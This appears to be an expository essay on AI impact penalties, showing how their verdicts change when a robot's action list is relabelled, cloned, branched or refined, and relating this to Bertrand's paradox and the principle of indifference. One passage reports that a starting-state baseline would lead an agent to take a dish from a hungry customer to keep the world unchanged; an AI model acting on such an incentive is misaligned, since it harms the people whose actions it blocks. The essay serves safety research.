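# Why AI impact penalties depend on how the action space is described

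## Side-effect penalties and the ways to redescribe an agent's actions

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent's action changes the world relative to some baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Researchers in AI safety have proposed such penalties since the mid-2010s as a partial remedy for incomplete reward functions. To compute a penalty, the designer must first specify which actions the agent has, how long a step lasts, and in what order the agent makes its choices. The same robot in the same room can be described in many such ways, and under some penalties the robot's best action depends on which description the designer used.

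*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of the problem. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can set a penalty for every possible disruption in advance. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021 that a side effect is an impact the agent does not need for its objective. By this definition, breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot can cross the room without doing it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the omelette requires it.

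### States, actions and values

Most proposals share one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out in its usual form. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a from the list A(s) available there. The environment returns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted reward: a reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

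Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. Both the list A(s) and the length of a step are inputs to this formula. The theory does not say where they come from.

The penalties can be tested in a very small world called the vase room. A robot starts on the near side of the room, with an intact vase in the middle. It can wait, or it can cross to the far side by going around the vase or through it, which breaks the vase permanently. The robot can keep moving back and forth afterwards. There are four physical states (near or far, vase intact or broken). The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact, but only two after it breaks. Each crossing takes one step, and the first earns a reward of 1 by the direct path or 0.9 by the detour, so without a penalty the robot goes through the vase.

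### The penalty and its baselines

The general form is

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · d(outcome of a, baseline).

Here d is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between outcome and baseline into a number, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) used the same form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, with a utility u minus μ times a penalty R. They wanted u bounded and R unbounded, so that even a huge gain in utility could never offset a huge impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into baseline and deviation measure and argued that each choice creates its own bad incentives. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treated the weight as a third design decision. Overman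 and Bayati (2026) still use this form in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, where they subtract λ times a deviation from a baseline action when choosing among a language-model agent's candidate actions.

In the vase room, counting the first step alone, the robot prefers the detour when 0.9 − λ·d(around) exceeds 1 − λ·d(through), that is, when

λ · [d(through) − d(around)] > 0.1.

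With a moderate weight λ, the penalty exceeds the 0.1 that the robot gains by breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette, so the robot avoids breaking the vase and still breaks the eggs.

Five baselines recur below. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the agent's actual previous state and replaces only its latest action with doing nothing. A random-policy baseline is what would happen, on average, if the agent chose its action at random. A reachable-futures baseline is the range of states or goals the agent could reach before it acted. Some deviation measures build on this last baseline. Relative reachability averages the loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, and attainable utility preservation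 adds up changes in Q-values for a set of auxiliary goals.

The starting-state baseline has a well-known defect. It gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing the world. In a toy sushi restaurant environment built by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent would take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Partly for this reason, researchers moved to an inaction baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still describes the typical baseline as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

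But "no action" needs a definition too. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special no-op action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Krakovna said on AXRP that toy environments usually include one, but that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become passive by suddenly stopping, and Lindner and colleagues add that inaction in a car on a highway probably ends in a crash. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the no-op. They imagine sending the AI's activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it, and they compare the world in which the signal arrives with the world in which it does not. Their baseline is an event in the world, so it does not depend on the action list. Most of the other baselines do, in different ways. A random policy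 selects actions from the list, the no-op is one entry in it, and stepwise inaction depends on how long one entry lasts.

### Six ways to rewrite the same choice

The robot's first choice in the vase room can go down on paper like this:

| Description | First menu | Second menu |
|---|---|---|
| Three actions | wait, around, through | none |
| Four actions | wait, around, through (first copy), through (second copy) | none |
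| Two stages | wait, move | after "move": around, through |

The robot can do the same things in every row. A new description of an agent's choices is a *redescription* if it leaves what the agent can bring about unchanged. This means that for every policy under the old description, some policy under the new one produces the same probabilities over physical events and rewards, including their clock times, and vice versa. A penalty is *invariant* under a redescription if the same physical conduct receives the same verdict before and after.

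*Relabelling* renames the actions one for one and leaves transitions and rewards unchanged. It doesn't change any reasonable penalty, as long as the penalty still uses the same no-op. If the code defines the no-op as "action 0", that reference has to be updated to the no-op's new label. Otherwise the baseline may become a different action, such as moving through the vase.

*Cloning* lists one action several times under different names. Each copy has the same transition probabilities and reward as the original. Cloning is the change from the table's first row to its second. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, say that in practice actions rarely all lead to different next states. They studied agents that earn a bonus for spreading their choices evenly over actions, a common way to encourage exploration. When two of three actions lead to the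 same state, an even spread sends the agent there too often. Their correction adds the probabilities of an action's duplicates to its own, which in a deterministic world amounts to merging the copies.

*Branching* replaces several actions on a menu with a single entry that opens a second menu containing them. It leads from the first row of the table to the third. Unless the text says otherwise, the extra stage takes no time, so no reward arrives, no discount applies, and the robot does not move. The operation is well known in game theory. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) gives an example with this shape, in which one tree offers three end points at once and another offers them in two steps. The two-step tree has four strategies, because a complete strategy also specifies what the player would have done at the second menu. In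 the vase room, two of them are "wait, and I would have gone around" and "wait, and I would have gone through". Both lead to waiting whatever happens, so they count as one plan, and both trees have three plans. For finite games without chance moves, Battigalli and colleagues prove that two trees share the same plans and end points (up to relabelling) exactly when one can be turned into the other by splitting or merging moves and by interchanging moves that players make in ignorance of each other. Interchanging requires more than one player, so only splitting and merging apply to a single agent.

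That theorem doesn't cover cloning, because a second "through" adds an end point to the tree, and Battigalli and colleagues compare trees before anyone assigns payoffs to the end points. The older, looser notion of equivalence treats strategies as equivalent if they always yield the same payoffs, so it counts the three-action and four-action lists as the same game. The physical criterion above also counts them as the same, because both copies of "through" break the same vase at the same moment.

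*Refinement* cuts one time step or action into several shorter ones, so the discount factor and rewards must be rescaled. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that if a step shrinks to a length δt, the discount factor becomes γ to the power δt and the reward per step becomes δt times the old rate. With γ = 0.9 and a crossing cut into three parts, each part has a discount factor of about 0.965. If the designer kept 0.9 for each part, the discount over the whole crossing would be 0.729, and the robot would become more short-sighted even though nothing physical had changed. The paper also proves that, even with the right scaling, the difference a single action makes to the Q-value shrinks in proportion to δt, which matters for any penalty built from such differences.

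*Adding compound actions* lets the agent choose whole courses of action, such as "go around the vase and come straight back", as well as basic actions. Sutton and colleagues call these courses of action *options* and define each by the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. Every policy that chooses among options corresponds to a policy over basic actions, though following that policy may require memory of which option is in progress. Adding options therefore gives an agent with memory no new behaviour.

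*Changing coordinates* matters when actions form a continuum. A robot faces a vase whose centre is one metre away and picks a heading up to 45 degrees to either side. It hits the vase if its path passes within half a metre of the centre, measured along the line through the centre perpendicular to the direction it faces. The designer can record the action as an angle or as the point where the path crosses that line. If all angles are equally likely, the robot hits the vase about 59 percent of the time. If all crossing points are equally likely, it does so 50 percent of the time. Bertrand's problem in the philosophy of probability rests on the same discrepancy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the rule for converting a probability density between coordinates by equating the probabilities of corresponding small intervals, so the density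 is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the map stretches each interval.

The stretching factor can change what a machine learns. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles and gave it a bonus for randomness. They measured the randomness either in the unbounded coordinates in which the policy draws its actions or in the bounded commands that the muscles receive. With the unbounded coordinates, 71 percent of muscle commands ended up close to a limit, compared with 19 percent with the bounded commands and 30 percent with no bonus. The experiment had no impact penalty, so it shows only that the choice of coordinates for a term in the objective can affect behaviour. One hopeful detail in the paper is that the stretching factor cancels when one divides an action's density under one policy by its density under another.

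### Changes that are more than notation

Giving the robot a gripper that can lift the vase aside, or a tube of glue, lets it do something new rather than merely redescribing its actions. A penalty may properly change in response, since breaking a vase rules out fewer future options if the robot can mend it. Removing a tool also changes what an agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one example, *tool unlearning*, as removing a tool from a language model's repertoire altogether.

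Two of the six operations are close to this line. Branching crosses it if the second menu takes time, because the robot then reaches the far side later. Refinement crosses it if the agent can change its mind between the short steps. If a robot has to finish each crossing it begins, refinement only describes its action in more detail, but a robot that can stop or swerve partway across the room has new options. Tallec and colleagues mean this second kind of refinement when they say that going from 10 actions per second to 50 should in principle only improve an agent's performance. The faster agent can reproduce the slower one's behaviour by repeating each action, but the slower one can't reproduce everything the faster one does. A penalty that gives a different result after this kind of refinement may therefore be responding to a real difference, so one has to check which kind took place before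 calling the change a fault.

### Whether invariance is worth asking for

Early warnings that impact penalties depend on description were about states rather than actions. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that a penalty might be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state and measures distance. Their example was a spinning fan, which is a constant environment under one representation and a constantly changing one under another. In 2018 Alexander Turner, who later devised attainable utility preservation, listed "representation-agnostic" among his desiderata for impact measures. He wanted agents that represent their perceptions or their guess at the world state differently, but do the same things with the same effects, to calculate roughly the same impact. Turner didn't mention the list of actions, but his reasoning applies to it too, since a robot that goes through the vase does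 the same thing with the same effects whether "through" appears on its list once or twice.

In August 2019, he wrote in a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) that the desiderata on the list should no longer be "our guiding star". He suspected that people who argue over desiderata often have different purposes for the measure in mind, and he thought it would be better to look directly at which designs help humans get an AI to do what they want. In July 2020, he added a note to the list saying he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures.

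Turner's second thoughts are a good reason not to treat invariance as a routine requirement. A designer could treat the action list as another design choice, like λ, and use a test run to check whether the two work together. If they don't, adjusting λ can correct a change in the scale of the penalty, but not a change that removes or reverses the difference between the two routes. Suppose that d(through) − d(around) is 0.15 on the three-action list and that λ is 1, so the robot takes the detour. If another list halves the difference to 0.075, the robot goes through the vase, and raising λ to 2 restores the detour. Overman and Bayati automate this adjustment by raising the weight after each observed failure. But if the new list makes d(through) equal to or smaller than d(around), the left side of the inequality is zero or negative for every positive λ, so tuning λ cannot make the robot go around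 the vase.

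## Bertrand's chord and the principle of indifference

To compare a robot's action with what would happen "on average", a designer must decide how much weight to give each alternative. Philosophers of probability have argued since the nineteenth century about the seemingly neutral choice of giving every entry on a list equal weight. Their examples help explain why the wording of an action list can matter so much.

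Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, as long as we are equally uncertain about each case. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes named the underlying rule the *principle of indifference*: if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, each has the same probability relative to what we know. For example, someone who knows of no reason to favour any face of a die gives each face a probability of 1/6. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher of science John Norton regards the idea behind the rule as close to a platitude, and asks how anyone could doubt that we should hold equal beliefs about two outcomes when we have no grounds for choosing between them.

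### Countries and cubes

Keynes supplied one of the standard counterexamples, which Norton retells. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3. But with the same information, we could also say that he comes from either France or the British Isles, and then France gets 1/2. If we instead list Ireland, England, Scotland and Wales separately, France gets 1/5.

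Norton finds it far-fetched that a description would have some property that justifies assigning equal probabilities under it alone. Even if one did, he adds, we might be too ignorant to know which one. Both are objections to treating one list, perhaps the one with the finest divisions, as the right one.

Continuous quantities have no finest list of possibilities. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre? If all side lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But these same cubes have faces of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

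### The chord

The most famous case comes from Joseph Bertrand's probability textbook of 1889. Draw a circle and an equilateral triangle inside it with its corners on the circle. Now draw a chord at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers turned the question round.)

Suppose the circle has radius R. A chord whose midpoint is a distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²), and a side of the triangle has length √3·R. The chord is therefore longer than the side exactly when d is less than R/2. There are at least three ways to find the probability that d is less than R/2.

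| Evenly distributed quantity | Where the long chords are | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, along the circumference | The second endpoint lies on the third of the circumference opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre, along a radius | The chord crosses the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Midpoint, over the area of the circle | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

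Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2007) argues that this verdict is ambiguous, because a question can lack a unique answer in two ways. It may be several questions in one, or it may be a single clear question to which our principles give conflicting answers. Only the second kind of failure counts against the principle of indifference, so its defenders can either split Bertrand's question into several or show that it has one right answer.

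Shackel also explains why a continuum is a problem for the principle. Infinitely many chords can't all have the same positive probability, so the principle can only give equal probability to *sets* of chords of equal size. That requires first choosing how to measure the size of a set of chords, and the circle doesn't determine which measure to use.

### Jaynes and the straws

The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second option. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that critics had applied the principle at the wrong level. Intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely, but we can often tell when two *problems* are the same. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the size of the circle, for instance, so it is the same problem for a small circle as for a large one and must have the same answer. Jaynes's method, which he called transformation groups, is to list the changes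 that leave the problem the same and require the probabilities to be unchanged by any of them. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and worked through three such changes.

The question doesn't specify which way an observer faces, so the probability density of the chord's midpoint can depend on its distance from the centre but not on its direction. All three classic answers pass this test of rotational symmetry.

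*Scale.* Draw a smaller circle inside the first, with the same centre. Among the straws that cross the smaller circle, the chords must follow the same pattern as in the larger one, only scaled down. Write G(s) for the probability that a chord passes within s·R of the centre. Jaynes's condition then amounts to

G(ab) = G(a) · G(b) for all a and b between 0 and 1,

and the solutions are the powers G(s) = s^q, with q greater than 0. The probability of a long chord is G(1/2), or (1/2)^q. The radius method corresponds to q = 1 and the midpoint method to q = 2. The endpoint method fails. If straws fall so that their endpoints are evenly distributed on the large circle, 33 percent of its chords are long, but in a circle half the size about 48 percent are.

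*Translation.* If the circle shifts slightly to one side, a straw that crosses both the old circle and the new one makes a chord with a different midpoint in each. Both sets of midpoints must follow the same distribution. When q = 1, the straws that point in any given direction are evenly spaced across the circle, and they remain so after the shift. When q = 2, straws are sparser near the old centre, so the pattern no longer fits the shifted circle. Only q = 1 meets this requirement, so the answer is 1/2.

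Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes argued that a calculation about ignorance could predict this because any other pattern would give different results for neighbouring circles, and a person who can't be sure of hitting the circle certainly lacks the skill to produce that difference.

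### The same symmetries, three answers

Jaynes thought it did "no violence to the problem" to imagine straws, but his critics disagree. Shackel objects that a straw is part of a long line that can cross many circles at once, and that Jaynes's translation step depends on this. Nothing in Bertrand's question ties a chord in one circle to the chord on the same line in another, so Shackel thinks Jaynes solved a narrower problem about straws.

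Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, sharpened the objection by applying the same three symmetries to other ways of picking a chord. Suppose someone throws a dart that goes through the middle of a straw, and the straw turns around the dart until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle slides sideways, the dart stays where it landed, so the probability density at that spot must be the same for the original and shifted circles. The density must therefore be uniform, which gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4.

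Or suppose that someone stands at the centre, spins a needle, walks to the edge in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. Only two angles matter, so the size and position of the circle impose no constraint. But the person may face any way before each spin, so both angles must be evenly distributed, and the probability of a long chord is 1/3. Drory tested a variant by balancing a thin stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords, or 34 percent, were long.

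The two experiments are compatible because each confirms an answer only for the procedure that produced its chords. Neither establishes which procedure Bertrand's "at random" refers to. This seems to refute the claim that symmetry alone settles the question, but it is a much weaker objection to the method, which Drory recommends for cases where the procedure is already known but the right quantity to spread evenly is hard to spot.

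The other way to defend the principle is to accept that there are several questions, one for each procedure, and apply the principle to each. Shackel replies, following van Fraassen, that the principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into definite probabilities. If somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle.

Applying the principle to the three methods themselves doesn't resolve the paradox, because the answer depends on how we group the methods, as in the example of the unknown country. If we don't know which method produced the chord and give each a weight of 1/3, the probability of a long chord is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3, or 13/36. But two of the methods choose points (endpoints or a midpoint) and one chooses a distance. If we give half the weight to each kind of method and split it equally within each kind, the probability is 19/48. If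 we consider all possible probability distributions rather than three, there are infinitely many ways to assign the weights, and Shackel concludes that the paradox recurs at every level.

### The defence since 2014

The most developed recent defence, *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2014), concerns this regress. It divides the problem in two. The "easy" part is to say what somebody tosses, such as a stick, two pebbles onto the circumference or one pebble into the disk. The "hard" part is to say what "at random" means once that is clear. The paper answers the hard part by averaging over all the ways of tossing the object.

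In a simple version, the stick lands in either the left or the right half of a range. Someone might toss it so that it always lands on the left, always on the right, or on either side equally often. The average chance of landing on the left over these three ways of tossing is (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi divided the range into larger and larger numbers of equal cells and found that the average was always uniform. This gives answers of 1/2 for the stick, 1/3 for two pebbles and 1/4 for one pebble.

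Shackel criticised this construction at length in a 2024 book, arguing that averaging over ways of tossing requires weights for them, and that different weights give different answers. Sassoli de Bianchi replied on 31 October 2026 in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, which proves that the choice of weights doesn't matter as long as the weights favour no part of the range. More exactly, the average is uniform if the weights over ways of tossing stay the same whenever one cuts the range into pieces of equal length and shuffles them, whatever else is true of the weights. So nobody has to pick one set of weights, and the regress stops at the first step.

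The condition about equal length is essential, as Sassoli de Bianchi acknowledges. He also proves that no probability distribution is unchanged both by these shuffles and by stretching some parts of the range while squeezing others. Suppose a distribution is uniform on the range from 0 to 2. Squeezing the first half into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and stretching the second half over the rest puts probability 1/2 in a quarter of the range, so the distribution is no longer uniform. Averaging therefore cannot determine which pieces are the same size, and in his view physics has to determine that. For a stick thrown onto a plane, the natural measure is the one that rotations and translations of the plane leave unchanged. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues that the paradox will keep arising "whenever the easy problem is left implicit".

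This answers the regress, but only after somebody has fixed what counts as equal, which was much of Shackel's complaint. Sassoli de Bianchi says the result can be called either a solution or a proof that Bertrand's question was incomplete, and thinks the choice is largely a matter of taste. In a finite case, the number of entries takes the place of length, and shuffling the countries on a list doesn't settle whether Ireland and Great Britain are one entry or two.

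Shackel finds the principle hard to give up. In a more recent article, he writes that if we rejected it, a person with equal reason to expect any card from a shuffled pack could still give the king of hearts and the ace of spades different probabilities.

### New labels, old probabilities

In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (2015), Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei think that the paradox is real but that people draw the wrong lesson from it. They consider spaces with a natural uniform probability, called the Haar measure, which the symmetries of the space leave unchanged. On a circle, for example, arcs of equal length get equal probability. *Labelling invariance* is roughly the claim that an event has the same uniform probability before and after we rename the outcomes one for one. Gyenis and Rédei prove that this claim is false and interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof of its failure.

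Van Fraassen's cube example shows how the principle of indifference fails. For a cube with a side of up to 2 centimetres, "the side is at most 1 centimetre" and "the volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre" describe the same event, but a uniform distribution over side lengths gives it probability 1/2 and a uniform distribution over volumes gives it 1/8.

According to Gyenis and Rédei, the probability of an event still does not depend on its name. If we start with an even spread over sides and convert it to volumes, the event keeps its probability of 1/2, and the distribution over volumes is uneven. The probability can change only when we rename the outcomes and then spread probability evenly over the new names. Rédei and Gyenis (2021) later held, in *The Maxim of Probabilism, with special regard to Reichenbach*, that a concept is probabilistic only if it is preserved under every relabelling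 that carries the probabilities along with it. Uniformity does not meet this condition, as the cubes show.

They conclude that the paradox does not refute the principle of indifference. But they also argue that no formulation of the principle can guarantee that its probabilities will be accurate or predict anything. They therefore claim much less for it than Jaynes, who wanted to predict where straws would fall.

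The distinction between converting a distribution and assigning a new uniform one is useful for impact penalties. When a designer lists "through" twice, the two copies can share the probability of the original, much as in the correction by Baram and colleagues, so the robot's average behaviour stays the same. The designer can instead give every entry on the new list equal weight, as a uniform random policy does, but this changes the average. The first procedure is unaffected by cloning by construction, but it assumes that the weights on the original list were sensible.

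### Norton on complete ignorance

Norton argues that the principle of indifference and the appeal to symmetry are both correct, and that the mistake is to assume that a probability distribution can represent ignorance.

He begins with an example that Richard von Mises made famous. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. Spreading probability evenly over the first ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine, while spreading it evenly over the second gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine than water. Nobody can say here that one description is more natural, because swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each into the other.

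If the two descriptions are on a par, then by symmetry the same formula should give the probabilities in both. Norton shows that this rules out an even spread over either ratio. A density proportional to 1/x meets the condition and gives "more water" a probability of 1/2, but other densities meet it too. The less we know, the more symmetries a distribution has to respect, and soon they contradict each other. Jaynes had earlier admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method unambiguously to the water and wine, and he suggested that the problem might leave so much open that no distribution could respect every symmetry.

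Norton proves that this can happen. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. Applying that change twice returns x, so we have no reason to prefer either description, and the probabilities should be the same for both. x is therefore as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. But 1 − √(2x − x²) also lies between 0 and 1, and applying it twice also returns x, so the same reasoning applies. This change sends 0.5 to about 0.134 and reverses the order of the numbers, so x must be as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both statements can hold only if x has no chance of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Starting from numbers other than 0.5 gives the same result for other intervals, which together cover the whole range, so the total probability would have to be zero instead of 1.

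Norton avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that degrees of belief add up like probabilities. Someone in complete ignorance should assign a single neutral degree of belief, which he writes as *I*, to every statement that is neither certain nor impossible. "The man is from France" gets *I*, and so do "he is from the British Isles", "he is from Ireland" and "he is not from France". Merging or splitting the entries on the list therefore doesn't change these degrees of belief. Norton gets the same result by imagining a code book in which somebody has swapped every message with its negation. A person who knows nothing about a message's content has no reason to change any belief on learning of the swap, except about messages that are bound to be true or false.

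The drawback is that *I* supports very little further reasoning. Norton acknowledges that it can't be added the way probabilities can, or updated on evidence by the usual rule, though he believes it is useful for reasoning about some indeterministic physical systems. A designer who wants to know what a robot's actions would do on average can't calculate it from *I*, because an average needs weights that add up to 1. For that purpose, Norton's argument is mainly a warning that equal weights on a list of actions are somebody's choice and don't follow from ignorance.

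### Halpern and Koller's theorem

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller investigate how far a method can draw useful conclusions and still give the same answer in every vocabulary. They start from the maximum entropy rule, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If nothing is known, the rule makes all possibilities equally likely. The probability that an object is colourful is then 1/2 if "colourful" is the only word in the language. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of those colours, the object is colourful in seven of the eight combinations of yes and no, so the probability is 7/8.

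Halpern and Koller call a method *representation-independent* if it gives matching answers after every translation that preserves the logical relations between statements and adds no information. Their main results, in plain terms, are these:

- Suppose that everything we are told is a plain fact and not a probability. A representation-independent method can then conclude that a statement is certainly true or certainly false when logic already settles it. Otherwise it can say only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1.
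- Suppose that the method must also ignore irrelevant additions, in the strong sense that a new vocabulary never changes its conclusions unless it restricts what was possible in the old one. The method then gives almost nothing beyond logical entailment, even when we are told some probabilities.
- No representation-independent method can treat unrelated statements as independent by default.

The exact conditions matter. In 1995 Halpern and Koller claimed the second result from a weaker condition about irrelevance, but they withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger showed it was wrong.

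A short argument shows roughly how the proofs work. Suppose that a method with no information assigns "colourful" a probability p strictly between 0 and 1. We may translate "colourful" as "red", so "red" must also have probability p, and so must "blue" and "green". But we may also translate "colourful" as "red, blue or green". If an object can have only one colour, "red, blue or green" must have probability both p and 3p, which is impossible.

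Halpern and Koller accept that a method may make use of the choice of language, because that choice often carries information about how the person who made it sees the world. But they also describe two agents that have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, and have not yet observed anything. It would be odd if the two reached different conclusions about the distance to a tree merely because their sensors differed.

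Halpern and Koller compromise by demanding invariance under some translations but not others. A user might insist that replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" makes no difference, but not care about replacing "red" with "sparrow". The user then starts from a *set* of probability distributions instead of a single one, chosen so that each acceptable translation turns it into the matching set in the new vocabulary. Halpern and Koller prove that this match is exactly what invariance requires, and that it persists as new information comes in, provided the user updates by relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another).

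The more translations the user wants conclusions to survive, the larger the set of distributions has to be, and the weaker the conclusions. If the conclusions must survive every translation, the user can conclude little beyond what the premises entail. A single uniform distribution is enough if each translation splits every possibility into the same number of parts. Listing each of a robot's actions twice would therefore not change the average under a uniform choice, but listing only "through" twice would.

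### Choosing what should make no difference

Jaynes based the choice of acceptable changes on the wording of the problem, Drory on the procedure that produces the chords, and Sassoli de Bianchi on the physics of the object being tossed. Halpern and Koller leave the choice to the user.

The designer of an impact penalty has one advantage over Bertrand's reader. Equal weights on a robot's action list are part of a standard of comparison that the designer stipulates, so they need not predict anything. Two lists can give two standards without contradiction, just as a cube can be measured by its side or by its volume. But the robot acts on the result, so the designer still needs a reason to choose one standard over the other.

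Physics can show whether one list is a redescription of the other, but not how much weight each entry should get. The test for a penalty is therefore to redescribe the robot's actions, recalculate the penalty from its published definition, and check whether the robot still prefers the same route. If it doesn't, the designer has to explain what information one list contains that the other lacks.

A designer might have a good reason to list "through" twice, such as believing that a careless robot would go through the vase twice as often as around it. In that case, it would be clearer to list the action once and write down the double weight. But "through" might also appear twice because two engineers wrote separate drivers for the same motor command, which doesn't justify calculating the penalty as if a broken vase were more normal.

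## The random policy as a baseline

A designer who needs a baseline can let the robot act at random and record what happens. A random policy needs no action labelled "do nothing", and it doesn't seem to favour any goal. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) add a practical reason in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. Working out what state the world would otherwise have been in requires counterfactual reasoning, and so a causal model of the environment, whereas their method needs only recordings of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random.

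Such a baseline applies the principle of indifference to the action list.

### Random choice in the vase room

Let b be the probability that a robot choosing uniformly breaks the vase with its first action. With three actions, b is 1/3. If the list contains "through" twice, two of the four entries break the vase and b is 1/2. If the robot chooses in two stages, it picks "move" half the time and then "through" in half of those cases, so b is 1/4.

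A simple deviation measure penalizes an action for its *excess breakage*, the amount by which its probability of breaking the vase exceeds b. Actions that fall below b get no penalty. "Through" always breaks the vase, so its excess breakage is 1 − b. "Around" has none, so the robot takes the detour when λ·(1 − b) exceeds 0.1.

| Description | b | Excess breakage of "through" | Weight λ needed for the detour |
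|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 1/3 | 2/3 | above 0.15 |
| Four actions | 1/2 | 1/2 | above 0.20 |
| Two stages | 1/4 | 3/4 | above 0.133 |

With λ = 0.16, the robot spares the vase under the first and third descriptions and breaks it under the second. With k copies of "through", the excess falls to 2/(k + 2), so for any fixed λ, the robot breaks the vase if there are enough copies. The designer can still correct this by raising λ.

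The result is different if the penalty is the absolute difference from b, which also penalizes breaking the vase *less* often than a random robot would. The penalty is then 1 − b for "through" and b for "around", a gap of 1 − 2b. This gap is 1/3 with three actions and zero with four. With three copies of "through", b is 3/5 and the gap is negative, so any positive λ adds to the robot's incentive to break the vase.

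If the measure instead keeps the sign, and credits the robot for breaking the vase less often than average, the gap is 1 on every list. The verdict then doesn't depend on the list, but only because b cancels when the robot compares two actions, which means the baseline no longer affects the choice.

### The arrow of time

Rahaman and colleagues wanted a penalty for irreversible changes in general, without having to name vases. They learn a function h that gives each state a number, with higher numbers for states that tend to come later. Given recordings made under some policy, training looks for the h that maximises

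average of [h(next state) − h(current state)] − c · (size of h),

where the second term stops h from growing without limit and c sets its strength. An agent that later moves from s to s′ loses λ · max{h(s′) − h(s), 0} from its reward. Moving around a room and back should leave h about level and cost nothing. Breaking a vase should raise h.

Rahaman and colleagues recognise that the result depends on whose actions are recorded. If the recordings showed someone practising kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, broken vases would come first and intact ones later, so h would rank them the wrong way round. They call such policies "demonic", after Maxwell's demon. Ideally they would average over all possible policies, but that is infeasible, so they use uniformly random actions instead. A random agent is too clumsy to repair pottery, and they argue that h will then reflect the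 dynamics of the environment rather than "the peculiarities of a particular agent".

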